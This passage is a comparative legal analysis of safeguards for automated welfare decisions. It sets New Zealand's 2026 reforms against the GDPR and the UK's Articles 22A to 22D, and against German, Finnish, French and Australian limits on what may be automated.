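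- **The whole Standard in legislation.** The ministry considered this even less flexible, and of "no extra benefit to clients in terms of transparency", since anyone can already read the Standard online.
- **External review of compliance.** There were too few people outside the ministry with the right skills, and the cost would be out of proportion for a single agency. An oversight body for all agencies would be more feasible.

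The argument from flexibility has some evidence behind it. In 2026 the ministry gave human reviewers real powers by rewriting a few lines of its Standard, without waiting for time in Parliament. But the same ease allowed it to weaken the duty to tell people that a computer had decided. The reply about transparency also misses much of the reason for putting a standard into law. Claimants can already read the Standard, but legal force would give them a clearer right to rely on it in court. The ministry saw this possibility and counted it as a disadvantage that people might interpret the Standard "as a legislative instrument". Regulations under the same Act go before the House of Representatives, which may disallow them, but the Standard does not go before the House.

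Parliament has shown that it can write precise safeguards without referring to any technology. In its account of the bill's clauses for Parliament, the government explained that people on Jobseeker Support or the Supported Living Payment need not supply a new medical certificate while they receive the hospital rate of benefit or a residential care subsidy. This rule protects a sick person whether a clerk or a computer handles the review, and replacing the software will not make it out of date.

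The ministry's objection to external review is harder to dismiss. A small country may have few people who can audit a benefit system and do not already work for the government. But this shortage is as much a reason to build an external review body before the power expands as to do without one.

The government also expects to save money. In its disclosure statement to Parliament, the ministry estimated that the whole Budget 2025 package on automated decision-making, which includes the 2025 law on mandatory reviews, would save $158 million over five years, net of operating costs. By the same estimate, the only policy in the 2026 Act that saves money is the change for children turning 18, which accounts for about $20.5 million of that total. CCS Disability Action cites a Budget 2026 figure of $55 million over four years in benefits that the government will not pay out. This figure cannot be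 added to the others or treated as a correction of them, because the periods and methods differ.

The ministry attributes the forecast savings on benefits partly to more correct payments and partly to an "increase in benefit suspensions and cancellations". Some of those suspensions will affect people who are no longer eligible, and others will affect eligible people who did not reply. The forecast does not separate the two groups. An agency that has promised such savings has a reason to prefer safeguards that do not reduce them by much.

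### Objections and replies

The Privacy Commissioner objected before the general power existed. In a submission of January 2025 on that year's extension, the deputy commissioner, Liz MacPherson, accepted that automation saves money but said its risks included inaccurate outputs, bias, decisions nobody can explain and a lack of accountability. She added that failures usually harm people who are already disadvantaged, citing Robodebt as an example. New Zealand's Privacy Act does not expressly deal with automated decisions, and the Commissioner had for some time wanted it to, as European law does. The ministry's Standard mattered more without such protections. MacPherson said the ministry had developed it in 2021 and, to her knowledge, had never fully reviewed it, and she recommended a review before the extension took effect on 1 July 2025.

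The ministry planned to start a review in March 2025 but did not publish the new Standard until May 2026, ten months after the extension began. It met the Act's three-year deadline with less than two months to spare. By then it was also asking for the general power. It answered the Commissioner's continuing concern by saying that, on balance, the new safeguards reduced the risk.

The New Zealand Law Society's *Social Security Amendment Bill* (2025) is a submission to the same parliamentary inquiry. According to RNZ (2025), the society wanted Parliament to drop the clause on automation. It was concerned about automating sanctions that call for judgement, such as making someone do community work or controlling how they spend their benefit, and it doubted that a Standard from 2022 would be an effective safeguard for those decisions. The 2026 Standard mentions sanctions explicitly but does not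 prevent the ministry from automating those that require judgement.

The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee met the ministry in October 2025. Its advice covered the breadth of the power, the complexity of the bill, the criteria for excusing people from its requirements, and how to divide powers between the chief executive and Parliament. The advice had some effect, and the Ministry of Social Development's *Automated Decision-Making in the welfare system*, an April 2026 addendum to the impact statement, proposes improvements to the safeguards and to the consultation on the Standard. A year earlier the ministry had thought that prescribing more about the Standard in law would reduce its flexibility too much, but now it accepted a list of topics. This was a modest concession, since the Standard already covered every topic on the list. The ministry's own quality assurance panel found that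 the addendum only "partially meets" its requirements, because consultation was limited.

The Human Rights Commission's complaint that the bill for the general power skipped select committee is easier to understand given that the much narrower 2025 extension went to one. That is why there are detailed submissions on the extension from the Privacy Commissioner and the Law Society. Upston described the later bill as implementing a change announced in Budget 2025, but people cannot comment on the text of safeguards from a Budget announcement.

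CCS Disability Action holds that a machine should never decide whether a disabled person gets the money they need to live. The government replies that the Act does not change the eligibility rules. That is true, but an eligible person can still lose a benefit by not answering. The ministry acknowledged in its impact statement that some disabled people may find it hard to respond in time. It relies on staff to grant extensions to those with a good reason, and on offering a choice of telephone, paper or a meeting.

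Automation can also help disabled people. In 2025 the ministry intended staff to assess every new medical certificate for the Supported Living Payment, which goes mainly to people with a lasting and severe restriction on their capacity for work. By May 2026 it planned to let software process those certificates too when nothing had changed, so that payments would continue without delay. CCS Disability Action's objection applies much more strongly to automatic suspension than to a system that can only approve payments.

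The ministry did not consult Māori specifically, although they are overrepresented among people on benefits. In the impact statement, the ministry said it expected its use of automation to be consistent with the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown, because the Standard requires it to deal with bias before a system starts. It then acknowledged that treating all claimants alike might not satisfy two of those principles, active protection and equity. The disclosure statement sent to Parliament in 2026 repeats most of this passage word for word but omits the acknowledgement.

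## The view that safeguards are rights of the person affected: European and British data protection law

In New Zealand, claimants depend on the ministry to write good rules for itself and follow them. European and British data protection law instead gives people rights to use against whoever automates a decision about them, such as a right to have a person look at the case. How much these rights help someone on a benefit depends on awkward drafting in the European text and how much the claimant can do after a payment has stopped.

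### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) gives people "the right not to be subject to" a decision that rests "solely" on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. Suspensions, cancellations and debts must count too, since they change what a person is entitled to or owes.

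Rijo explains that the European data protection authorities, in their 2017 guidelines, read the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision as a prohibition, though the phrase could mean only that people may object. If it is a prohibition, an agency that makes such a decision without a valid exception breaks the law even if nobody objects. This matters for benefits because many claimants will not know that a computer made the decision.

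The exceptions allow an organisation to automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Benefit agencies normally rely on legal authorisation. Consent would mean little from somebody who needs the money for rent.

The law that authorises the decisions must itself lay down "suitable measures" to protect the people affected. A statute that allowed a computer to cancel benefits but included no such measures would fail this test, however careful the agency was in practice. A European state that copied New Zealand's arrangement might also have trouble meeting it, because most of the detailed protection there is in the ADM Standard, not the Act.

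Article 22(4) is stricter about "special categories" of data, which include health and ethnicity. An organisation may base an automated decision on them only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and in either case it must have suitable measures in place. Decisions on sickness and disability benefits usually fall under this rule, since a medical certificate is health data.

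### A list of rights that omits benefits

For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives people at least the rights to have a human step in, put their own side of the case and challenge the outcome. It lists no rights for decisions that a law authorises. Oddly, this means that a tenant refused housing benefit has whatever rights the national statute provides, even though a customer refused a phone contract has all three listed rights.

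Under recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble, automated decisions should "in any case" be subject to suitable safeguards, which should include information, human intervention, a chance to express a view, an explanation and a way to challenge the decision. The words "in any case" seem to cover all three exceptions. The drafters may have assumed that parliaments would tailor the measures to each scheme and that claimants could appeal anyway, but the recital is evidence against this.

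A recital, like New Zealand's explanatory note, can guide the interpretation of a law but cannot add a duty to it. The Court of Justice of the EU relied on recital 71 in 2025 when it recognised a right to an explanation, and a court could use the same recital to decide which measures are "suitable" for decisions on benefits.

Suppose three countries automate the suspension of housing benefit:

- The first passes a law that authorises the computer and has no safeguards. It clearly breaches Article 22.
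- The second copies the three rights from Article 22(3) into its law, and almost certainly complies.
- The third requires four weeks' warning, a yearly audit and a right of appeal to a tribunal, but does not let claimants ask for an official to step in. It might comply, because the article does not expressly require human intervention here, or it might not, because the recital does mention it.

Claimants might well prefer the third country's law to the second's. Four weeks' warning can prevent a missed rent payment, whereas the three listed rights may help only after the benefit has stopped. The gap in Article 22(3) therefore allows better safeguards as well as worse ones.

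Article 23 also allows a state to restrict the rights themselves by legislation to protect certain public interests, including social security. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate and respect the essence of people's fundamental rights. The legislation must also contain specific provisions, where relevant, on matters such as the scope of the restriction and the safeguards against abuse.

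### The EU's proposed changes

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that Article 22 would set out when organisations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would abandon a prohibition that has limited exceptions.

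The change could matter in doubtful cases, such as the third country's law above, even though the present article also permits automated decisions under certain conditions. Courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, so doubt now counts against the agency, but it might well count against the claimant if the law started from permission.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, has moved back towards the existing text. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise that appeared to drop the changes to the "architecture of Article 22". The Council of the EU's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions except under specific conditions. It would make the contract exception easier to use by letting a company automate a decision that a human could have made.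 That change would not affect benefits paid under a statute.

The May draft would also let an agency refuse a person's request for access to their data, or charge for it, if the agency could show that the person had an abusive intention, such as a "deliberate intention to adversely affect and burden public authorities". Repeated requests would not be enough to prove this, and the agency would have to give its reasons. But Rijo notes that most people discover automated decisions by requesting access to their data, so an agency that interpreted abuse loosely could block the main route to an explanation.

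None of this is law yet, and the existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree. The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Four days later, Rijo reported that the European Parliament had no position yet (*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Two of Parliament's committees had published a joint draft in June. According to MLex, it largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee (*Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Cornelißen expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 and warns that any line of the text could still change (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

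### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has now replaced its Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

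Article 22A defines a "significant decision" as one that has a legal effect or a similarly significant effect for the person. The effect does not have to be bad, so an automatic grant of Universal Credit is a significant decision, which helps people who are awarded too low a rate. The parallel rules for law enforcement, in the same section of the Act, cover only "adverse" effects. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

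For significant decisions that are solely automated and use personal data, Article 22C requires the organisation to have safeguards in place. These must include measures that:

- provide the person with information about the decisions
- enable the person to make representations about them
- enable the person to obtain human intervention
- enable the person to contest the decisions.

Britain has relaxed the prohibition, but its list of rights expressly covers people on benefits. Britain's list applies whether the organisation relies on a contract, consent or a statute, unlike the EU's.

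However, the list gives little detail. "Information" might mean the reasons for a decision or only the fact that a computer made it. Article 22C sets no deadline for human intervention and does not require the official who intervenes to have the power to change the result, whereas New Zealand's ministry requires its reviewers to have that power. The article also does not require payments to continue while the claimant waits.

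Article 22B sets a stricter rule for sensitive data. An organisation may not automate a significant decision that relies even partly on such data unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the person has explicitly agreed to the use of all the data behind the decision. The second is that the use of the data meets the test of substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

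Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's decisions, so it probably provides the legal authority to automate a decision on a disability benefit that depends on a medical report. The government would still have to satisfy the public interest test, but paying disability benefits correctly is obviously in the public interest. Article 22B may therefore restrict private companies more than the benefits department.

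Article 22D lets the Secretary of State change parts of this scheme by regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The regulations may add safeguards, specify how and when organisations must provide the existing ones, or rule out inadequate measures. They cannot amend Article 22C, so a minister cannot use them to remove the right to human intervention.

A minister could still weaken the protection indirectly, because regulations may also declare whether a certain kind of case has meaningful human involvement. If a minister declared that an official's quick look at a batch of suspensions was meaningful, none of the four safeguards would apply to those suspensions. The minister may also decide which effects are "similarly significant", but this power does not cover legal effects, so the minister could not use it to exclude the refusal of a benefit.

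The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in Britain, opened a consultation on updated guidance on 31 March 2026. Erskine-Fox describes its approach as "allow-with-safeguards", in place of "ban-with-exceptions". Guidance can help an agency work out what the four safeguards require, but the Commissioner cannot use it to add a fifth or to require a parliament-style debate before an agency automates suspensions. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* ranks the new rules among the most significant departures from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

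An agency can also avoid Article 22C by involving an official. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) points out that the four safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influences the outcome. Huq argues that officials' ordinary duty to make reasonable inquiries should then cover whether the system is suitable and reliable. Courts apply that duty leniently, intervening only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

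### What an explanation must contain

The right to an explanation comes from Article 15 of the GDPR; Article 22 does not mention explanations. Under Article 15, people can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. If the organisation makes solely automated decisions, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on this phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU.

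A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman in Austria, whom the court calls CK, because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had calculated automatically that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked how, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her also indicated that her credit standing was very good, contradicting the assessment behind the refusal.

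The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret. It lost in October 2019. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing new. She challenged the refusal in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value for each factor and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

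The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 27 February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, adds that the person must also be able to understand how the organisation used those data.

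An organisation cannot use a system's complexity as a reason not to explain a decision. Giving people a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most could not understand either. The court suggested that for a credit score it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

If the organisation believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. National law cannot automatically exclude the right to an explanation when a trade secret is at stake. This is relevant to benefit agencies that buy their software from a company.

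The case was about a private business, but Article 15 also applies to public bodies and covers automated decisions under all three exceptions. A government could object that the court saw the main purpose of the explanation as helping people use the rights in Article 22(3), which do not expressly cover benefits. This objection is weak because the court also held that access to data lets people check whether an organisation has acted lawfully, and claimants need to do that whichever exception the agency relies on.

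### A letter refusing housing benefit

An agency could satisfy the judgment with quite a short letter. The claimant, figures and rules in this one are imaginary.

> Dear Ms Keller,
>
> We have refused your application for housing benefit of 2 June. A computer program made this decision, and no official took part in it.
>
> The program compared your average monthly income with the limit for a household of your size. It used these facts:
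>
> - Two people live in your home, according to the population register.
> - Your employer told the tax office that you earned €1,650 in March, €1,650 in April and €2,700 in May.
>
> Your average income over the three months was €2,000. The limit for two people is €1,900, so you did not qualify.
>
> You would have qualified if you had earned €2,400 or less in May. You would also have qualified if three people lived in your home, because the limit would then have been €2,200. Your rent and savings did not affect the decision.
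>
> We will not pay anything towards your rent. You can apply again if your income falls or your household grows.
>
> If any of these facts is wrong, or there is something else we should know, please tell us. You can ask for an official to look at your case, and you can challenge the decision. The enclosed sheet explains how to do this and by when.

Suppose Ms Keller's wages for May included a holiday bonus of €1,050. She can see from the letter that the program treated the bonus as part of her regular income. All the facts in the letter are correct, so checking her data would not have helped. But she can dispute the rule by arguing that the law does not allow the agency to count a single bonus this way. If she is right, the agency has probably made the same mistake with other people.

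The judgment requires the facts, the method and the calculation. The paragraph about when she would have qualified follows a suggestion the court made, which was not a rule for every case. Article 15 itself covers the consequences of the decision. The rights in the last paragraph would have to come from national law in an EU country, and in Britain they would come from Article 22C. British courts may take the 2025 judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

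Under Article 15, a claimant has to ask for this explanation. If the agency includes it in the letter, she doesn't have to request it and wait for the answer while her rent is due, and the agency doesn't have to answer a separate request. New Zealand's ADM Standard requires only general information about the automation, so a letter there could omit everything about Ms Keller's wages.

The letter is easy to write because the program applies a simple rule. A statistical model might combine 50 facts about a claimant, and many changes to those facts could reverse the result. The agency would have to choose which changes to mention, and it could choose ones that tell the claimant little, such as their being three years older. An agency that has to explain its decisions therefore has a good reason to prefer simple rules.

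### The case for rights, and the burden on claimants

The main advantage of a listed right is that a person harmed by a decision can use it without trusting the agency. An official cannot waive a claimant's right to contest a decision under Article 22C in the way that, in New Zealand, an official can accept the risk of leftover bias or the chief executive can approve exceptions to the Standard. CK could take her complaint to an authority and then to the courts without having to persuade Dun & Bradstreet that its methods were unfair.

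Claimants also know things that the agency does not. A carer or a relative can tell an official that the carer was in hospital when a form was due, which a test of the software would not reveal. And a single claim can expose a fault that affects many people, as Ms Keller's might.

But these rights put the work on the claimant, who may be ill, short of money or unable to understand the letter. CK had an order from the authority and a final court ruling in her favour, yet more than five years after that ruling she still had no proper explanation. Even then, the Court of Justice only interpreted the law and sent the case back to Vienna. Someone who needs housing benefit to pay next month's rent can't wait that long. Rijo does report a faster result after the judgment, when an Austrian court in May 2025 gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the required information.

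The rights also tend to start too late. Article 22C concerns decisions "taken" about a person, so an agency could stop a payment first and hear the person's objections afterwards. And the rights help only those who use them. If a faulty program suspends payments to 10,000 people and 200 complain, the agency could correct those 200 cases under Article 22C and leave the others uncorrected, although other laws might require it to do more.

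Supporters can reply that claimants do not have to protect their rights alone. If Article 22 is a prohibition, a European state must put suitable measures into law before it automates decisions, whether or not anyone complains. Regulators can also impose fines, although member states may exempt public bodies from them. Rijo links Uber's €825 million fine to automated decisions under Article 22. In Britain, a new statutory system for handling data protection complaints began on 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

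Rights can also apply before a decision takes effect. A European country's parliament could include advance warning among its suitable measures, and a British minister could use Article 22D to require agencies to hear from claimants before suspending a benefit. This answers the objection about timing well, but it requires lawmakers to do more than the current texts expressly demand. Under Article 22C as it stands, a carer in hospital would have all four rights but might have no money until she was well enough to use them.

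## The view that safeguards are limits on what may be automated

Some legislators, ombudsmen and lawyers want the law to reserve certain decisions for people, however good the notice, explanations and appeals may be. If the law had barred the computer from stopping the payment of the carer in hospital, she would not need the rights in Article 22C.

Supporters of this view propose different limits. Under a limit on discretion, officials must make the decisions that call for judgement. Under a limit on adverse decisions, officials must decide every refusal, reduction, suspension, cancellation and debt, even where a simple rule settles the matter. A limit on opaque systems rules out software whose results nobody can explain, whatever it decides. A program that ends a child payment on the child's 18th birthday breaks only the limit on adverse decisions. A statistical model that selects people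 for a discretionary hardship grant and passes everyone else to an official may break the limits on discretion and opacity, but it doesn't break the limit on adverse decisions because it never refuses anyone.

### Germany's bar on automated discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lexmea online edition) allows a computer to issue an official decision entirely by itself only if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

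German lawyers distinguish discretion from a margin of judgement. Discretion is a choice about what to do once a rule's conditions are met, such as whether to waive a debt. A margin of judgement is latitude in deciding whether a vague condition is met. German courts grant it sparingly, for example to examiners marking a paper, and treat most vague terms as having one correct application that a judge can check in full. A condition such as "good reason" might therefore involve no margin of judgement in the German sense, and so fall outside the bar, although no simple program could apply it.

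Section 35a requires separate legal permission, so an agency cannot start automating on its own initiative. One such permission, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets regional broadcasters issue notices about the broadcasting fee automatically and, like section 35a, excludes decisions that involve discretion or a margin of judgement. The fee suits automation well because it is a flat charge on each home. The state parliament, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2021), added a section 35a to the state's procedure act. It also required agencies that automate decisions to consider any significant facts a person supplies that the program would not detect.

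Ludwigs and Velling point out that the German Act of 1976 already allowed agencies to issue decisions "with the help of automatic devices" and allowed exceptions to the duties to hear the person and give reasons. Legislators have thus limited what a computer may decide, but they have also relaxed the duties of agencies that use one.

### A looser rule for German benefits

In Germany, the limit is looser for benefits than for broadcasting fees. Social Code Book X, which governs the procedure for social benefits, has a separate provision, section 31a, in force since January 2017 (*Zehntes Buch Sozialgesetzbuch*, edition of the federal employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit). It permits a fully automated decision as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It does not mention discretion or a margin of judgement, or require a further law to permit each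 use.

The law is probably best read as treating a power to judge the individual case as itself a reason for an official to handle it. But the wording does not settle this, and an agency could argue that discretionary benefit decisions may be automated because the legislature deliberately left out a bar on doing so. The agency is also the first to decide whether there is a reason for an official to handle a case.

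Section 31a also contains the duty that Baden-Württemberg later copied. Under that duty, an agency that had heard about Ms Keller's holiday bonus would have to take it into account if it mattered to her case, even if the program had no field for bonuses. In practice, the agency needs a way to spot messages the program can't use and pass them to an official. This is better than discarding them, but it helps only people who know they have something relevant to report and are well enough to report it.

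They may also not know in time to mention a relevant fact. Under section 24 of the same code, an agency must normally let people comment on the relevant facts before it interferes with their rights. It may skip this step when it issues similar decisions in large numbers, or when it adjusts an income-related benefit to changed circumstances. Benefit software routinely does both. A claimant who first learns of a reduction from the letter has had no particular reason to mention a bonus.

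### Finland's test before the case arrives

Finland added chapter 8b to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. It requires agencies to identify in advance which circumstances call for case-by-case consideration. A computer may decide a case if none of those circumstances is present, or if an official has already assessed any that are. The computer must also follow processing rules that the agency wrote beforehand. This requirement excludes models that derive their own rules from data.

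This allows a more precise division of work than barring automation for a whole type of decision. For example, an official could assess whether a student's illness justified a break in studies and leave the computer to calculate the grant. The weakness is that the agency draws up the list of circumstances. If it did not anticipate a claimant whose post went to a women's refuge, the program will treat her case as ordinary.

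### Keeping refusals and cancellations with people

The argument for limiting automated adverse decisions is that a wrongful refusal or suspension usually does a claimant more harm than an overpayment, and the people least able to challenge it suffer most. It therefore makes sense to allow automated approvals but require a person to make any decision to refuse or suspend a benefit.

In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to an Australian Senate committee, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) combine this limit with the one on discretion. They would generally forbid automating decisions that involve discretion, evaluative judgement or states of mind, except those "for the clear and unambiguous benefit of the affected person". In their view, rejections need more human oversight because of the harm they do.

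Finland's law makes a milder distinction. If a decision gives people less than they asked for, they must have a free way to request a correction. New York's 2024 law on automated decisions by state agencies was originally stricter and also covered decisions to grant benefits. It barred agencies from automating functions related to public assistance without continuing, meaningful human review. Amendments in 2025 turned it largely into a disclosure law that deals with listing automated hiring tools and keeping an inventory of the state's AI systems.

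A limit on automating adverse decisions is hard to draw because it is not always clear what counts as one. A program that awards €400 a month to someone entitled to €450 has granted a benefit and also refused €50 of it. If a payment ends after 26 weeks unless the claimant reapplies, nobody has cancelled anything. Legislation can also produce a refusal that neither a computer nor an official makes. Australia's new disability insurance law treats a request to reassess a person's support plan as refused if the agency has not decided within 90 days whether to do so. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) presents this as a help to participants, who can then seek a review instead of applying again. It may well help them, but a rule about who may refuse a request would not cover it.

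The limit works better if it depends on the result for the claimant. An official would have to act before anyone received less than they had been getting or had asked for, whether the law called this a refusal, an expiry or an adjustment. That would cover many trivial cases, such as an undated claim form, so a sensible law would let the program return such forms for completion.

### Keeping out systems that nobody can explain

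France has the best-known limit on opaque systems. In June 2018, its Constitutional Council upheld a law that let public bodies base individual decisions entirely on an algorithm, but only because of certain guarantees (decision 2018-765 DC). The body must be able to explain to the person, intelligibly and in detail, how the algorithm handled their case. The Council concluded that a public body may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

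The restriction on self-learning systems is narrower than a ban on machine learning. An agency could train a statistical model on past claims, freeze it and use the same version for a year, because the model would not be revising its own rules. The agency would still have to leave a decision to an official if it could not explain the result properly.

The French guarantees also forbid a public body to rely on the algorithm alone when a person asks it to reconsider a decision. This prevents the body from automatically confirming an algorithm's mistake, without restricting the first decision. The law also forbids decisions based solely on an algorithm if the algorithm uses sensitive data, such as health data, or if secrecy prevents the body from disclosing the main features of how the algorithm works. The rule on health data would exclude much of what New Zealand's software does with medical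 certificates.

New Zealand has no such limit, but the New Zealand Law Society supports constraints on automated decisions, particularly in government departments and courts, in *Strengthening the rule of law in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025). It suggests these could include avoiding "black-box algorithms" and requiring human oversight. It also accepts that automation can make decisions faster and in some cases strengthen the rule of law.

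For benefits, this limit would change little now, because agencies mostly use rule-based systems. Robodebt would have passed, because its method of dividing annual income by 26 was easy to follow. The limit is more valuable as a precaution, because it would stop an agency from replacing those rules with a cheaper model that nobody can explain.

### Australia's decision to automate discretion

Australia has taken nearly the opposite course to section 35a. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support such as personal care and equipment for people with permanent and significant disabilities. On 19 August 2026, Parliament passed a bill to change the scheme, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). The Federal Register of Legislation (2026) lists the resulting *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* as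 in force.

The bill had several purposes, including slowing the scheme's growth and fighting fraud. Its provisions on automation, explained in the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), allow the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme to arrange for computer programs to act in the chief executive's place. The health department's summary of the Senate's later amendments lists no change to these provisions. Section 59B(4) expressly includes actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues know of no precedent for this in Australian law. Section 6A of the social security law does not mention discretion, either to include or to exclude it.

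The power initially covers four sections of the NDIS Act. One concerns how plans group a person's supports, and the other three concern claims, payments and maximum prices. The minister may add any other section by a legislative instrument, which Parliament can reject. If a section involves judgement, the minister must first be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate", a word that is no clearer here than in New Zealand.

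Before a program makes an evaluative decision, the chief executive must turn the judgement into rules in a "standard operating procedure instrument". The method has several steps:

- The chief executive lists particular circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from each.
- Those circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect.
- The outcomes must be consistent with how the chief executive could decide.
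- If a case fits none of the listed circumstances, a person decides it.

The memorandum gives the example of a claim for a cheap piece of assistive equipment. A program could approve the claim if the item costs less than a set amount, is on an approved list and fits the person's plan. Otherwise the claim would go to an official.

The government argues that this leaves real discretion with people, and it has a good case for the sections now on the list. Australian statutes often require an official to be "satisfied" of something that takes no judgement to check. For example, the agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is satisfied that, among other things, it arrived in time. The law treats this satisfaction as a state of mind, although reaching it only requires comparing two dates. A ban on automating every decision that legally requires a state of mind would therefore prevent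 computers from doing even this check.

The agency also handles more than 660,000 claims a day. Spending five minutes on each would take about 7,300 full-time officials. The Parliament of Australia's memorandum describes manual processing as not operationally possible, and few people would want the agency to try it, because a carer's wages may depend on prompt payment of a claim.

These arguments do not justify the minister's power to add almost any other section. The government said the power was needed because the agency was still designing some of the systems and some of the rules still had to be agreed with the states. Brennan and colleagues reply that whether a decision suits automation depends on how well the proposed system works, so Parliament has nothing to approve until the government can show how well it works. They note that the power could in theory lead to total automation of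 the scheme.

They also object that Parliament cannot reject the chief executive's instrument, although it can reject the minister's. After the Senate committee's inquiry, the government added a duty to publish the proposed instrument seven days before making it. In *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026* (2026), the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says this gives people time to understand the arrangements, and promises "appropriate safeguards and oversight". People could read the rules in that time, but they would be unlikely to get them changed.

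The power to correct automated decisions is also limited. The chief executive may replace a computer's decision that is "not correct or preferable", and may backdate the replacement so that the person loses nothing. But the chief executive cannot delegate this power, because the government wanted responsibility to rest with that office. An ordinary official who notices an obvious mistake therefore cannot use the power to correct it. Brennan and colleagues expect a bottleneck, with every request going to one office that has no duty to consider it. Participants keep whatever rights of review they had.

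### A good reason for not replying

The Australian method converts a judgement into rules and then automates the rules, which can lose part of the original law. Suppose a benefit law reads, "The agency must suspend the payment of a person who has not replied to a review, unless there is a good reason for not replying." To apply it, an official has to find out why the person did not reply and decide whether the reason is good enough. The agency then wants to automate suspensions, so the rule becomes, "The agency must suspend the payment of a person who has not replied by day 20." A program can apply the new rule without error, but the rule omits the exception for people with a good reason.

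| What happened | "Unless there is a good reason" | "No reply by day 20" |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant took a full-time job and ignored the letter | Payment stops | Payment stops |
| The claimant had a stroke on day 12, and his wife phoned on day 18 | Payment continues | Payment stops |
| The claimant had a stroke on day 12, and nobody phoned | Depends on whether an official finds out | Payment stops |
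| The agency sent the letter to an old address by mistake | Payment continues once an official notices | Payment stops |

The second wording leaves no discretion and has no vague terms, so formally a computer may apply it even under a strict limit. Whether the limit has worked as a safeguard depends partly on who changed the wording.

If the agency changed only its software, it has broken the law, because the statute still protects people with a good reason and the program makes no exception for them. Brennan and colleagues quote the New South Wales Ombudsman's warning that when automation means officials no longer exercise genuine discretion, the system conflicts with the statute that granted that discretion, and its outputs are unlawful. The Australian agencies made this kind of mistake when they kept cancelling job seekers' payments after Parliament had given officials more discretion.

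Objecting is harder if the legislature itself amended the law to replace the discretion with a fixed date, because Parliament created the discretion and may abolish it. Fixed dates also let claimants know where they stand and spare them from explaining an illness to a stranger. Every tax system has deadlines, and people do not generally regard them as evasions.

Even so, the new rule defeats the purpose of the limit, which was to make sure somebody considered the stroke before the money stopped. The claimant is as ill and as eligible for the benefit as he was under the old wording. The only change is that his illness no longer counts, and the legislature made that change to suit the software. Germany's duty to consider facts that a claimant supplies would not by itself protect him either, because it covers only facts that matter to the case, and under the new wording the reason for his silence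 does not matter.

In Germany, an older part of the same code would help him. If an agency set the deadline itself, section 26 lets it extend the deadline even after it has passed, especially where the consequences would be unfair. If the deadline is in a statute, section 27 entitles a person who missed it through no fault of their own to have the lapse undone. Within two weeks of the obstacle ending, he must apply and do what he failed to do. If the claimant were well enough to deal with his post on day 50, he would have until day 64 to send the form and explain, though by then he may have had no income for a month. The legislature can also exclude this relief for a particular deadline. Where the relief is available, his reason for missing the deadline counts again, and a person will probably have to judge it.

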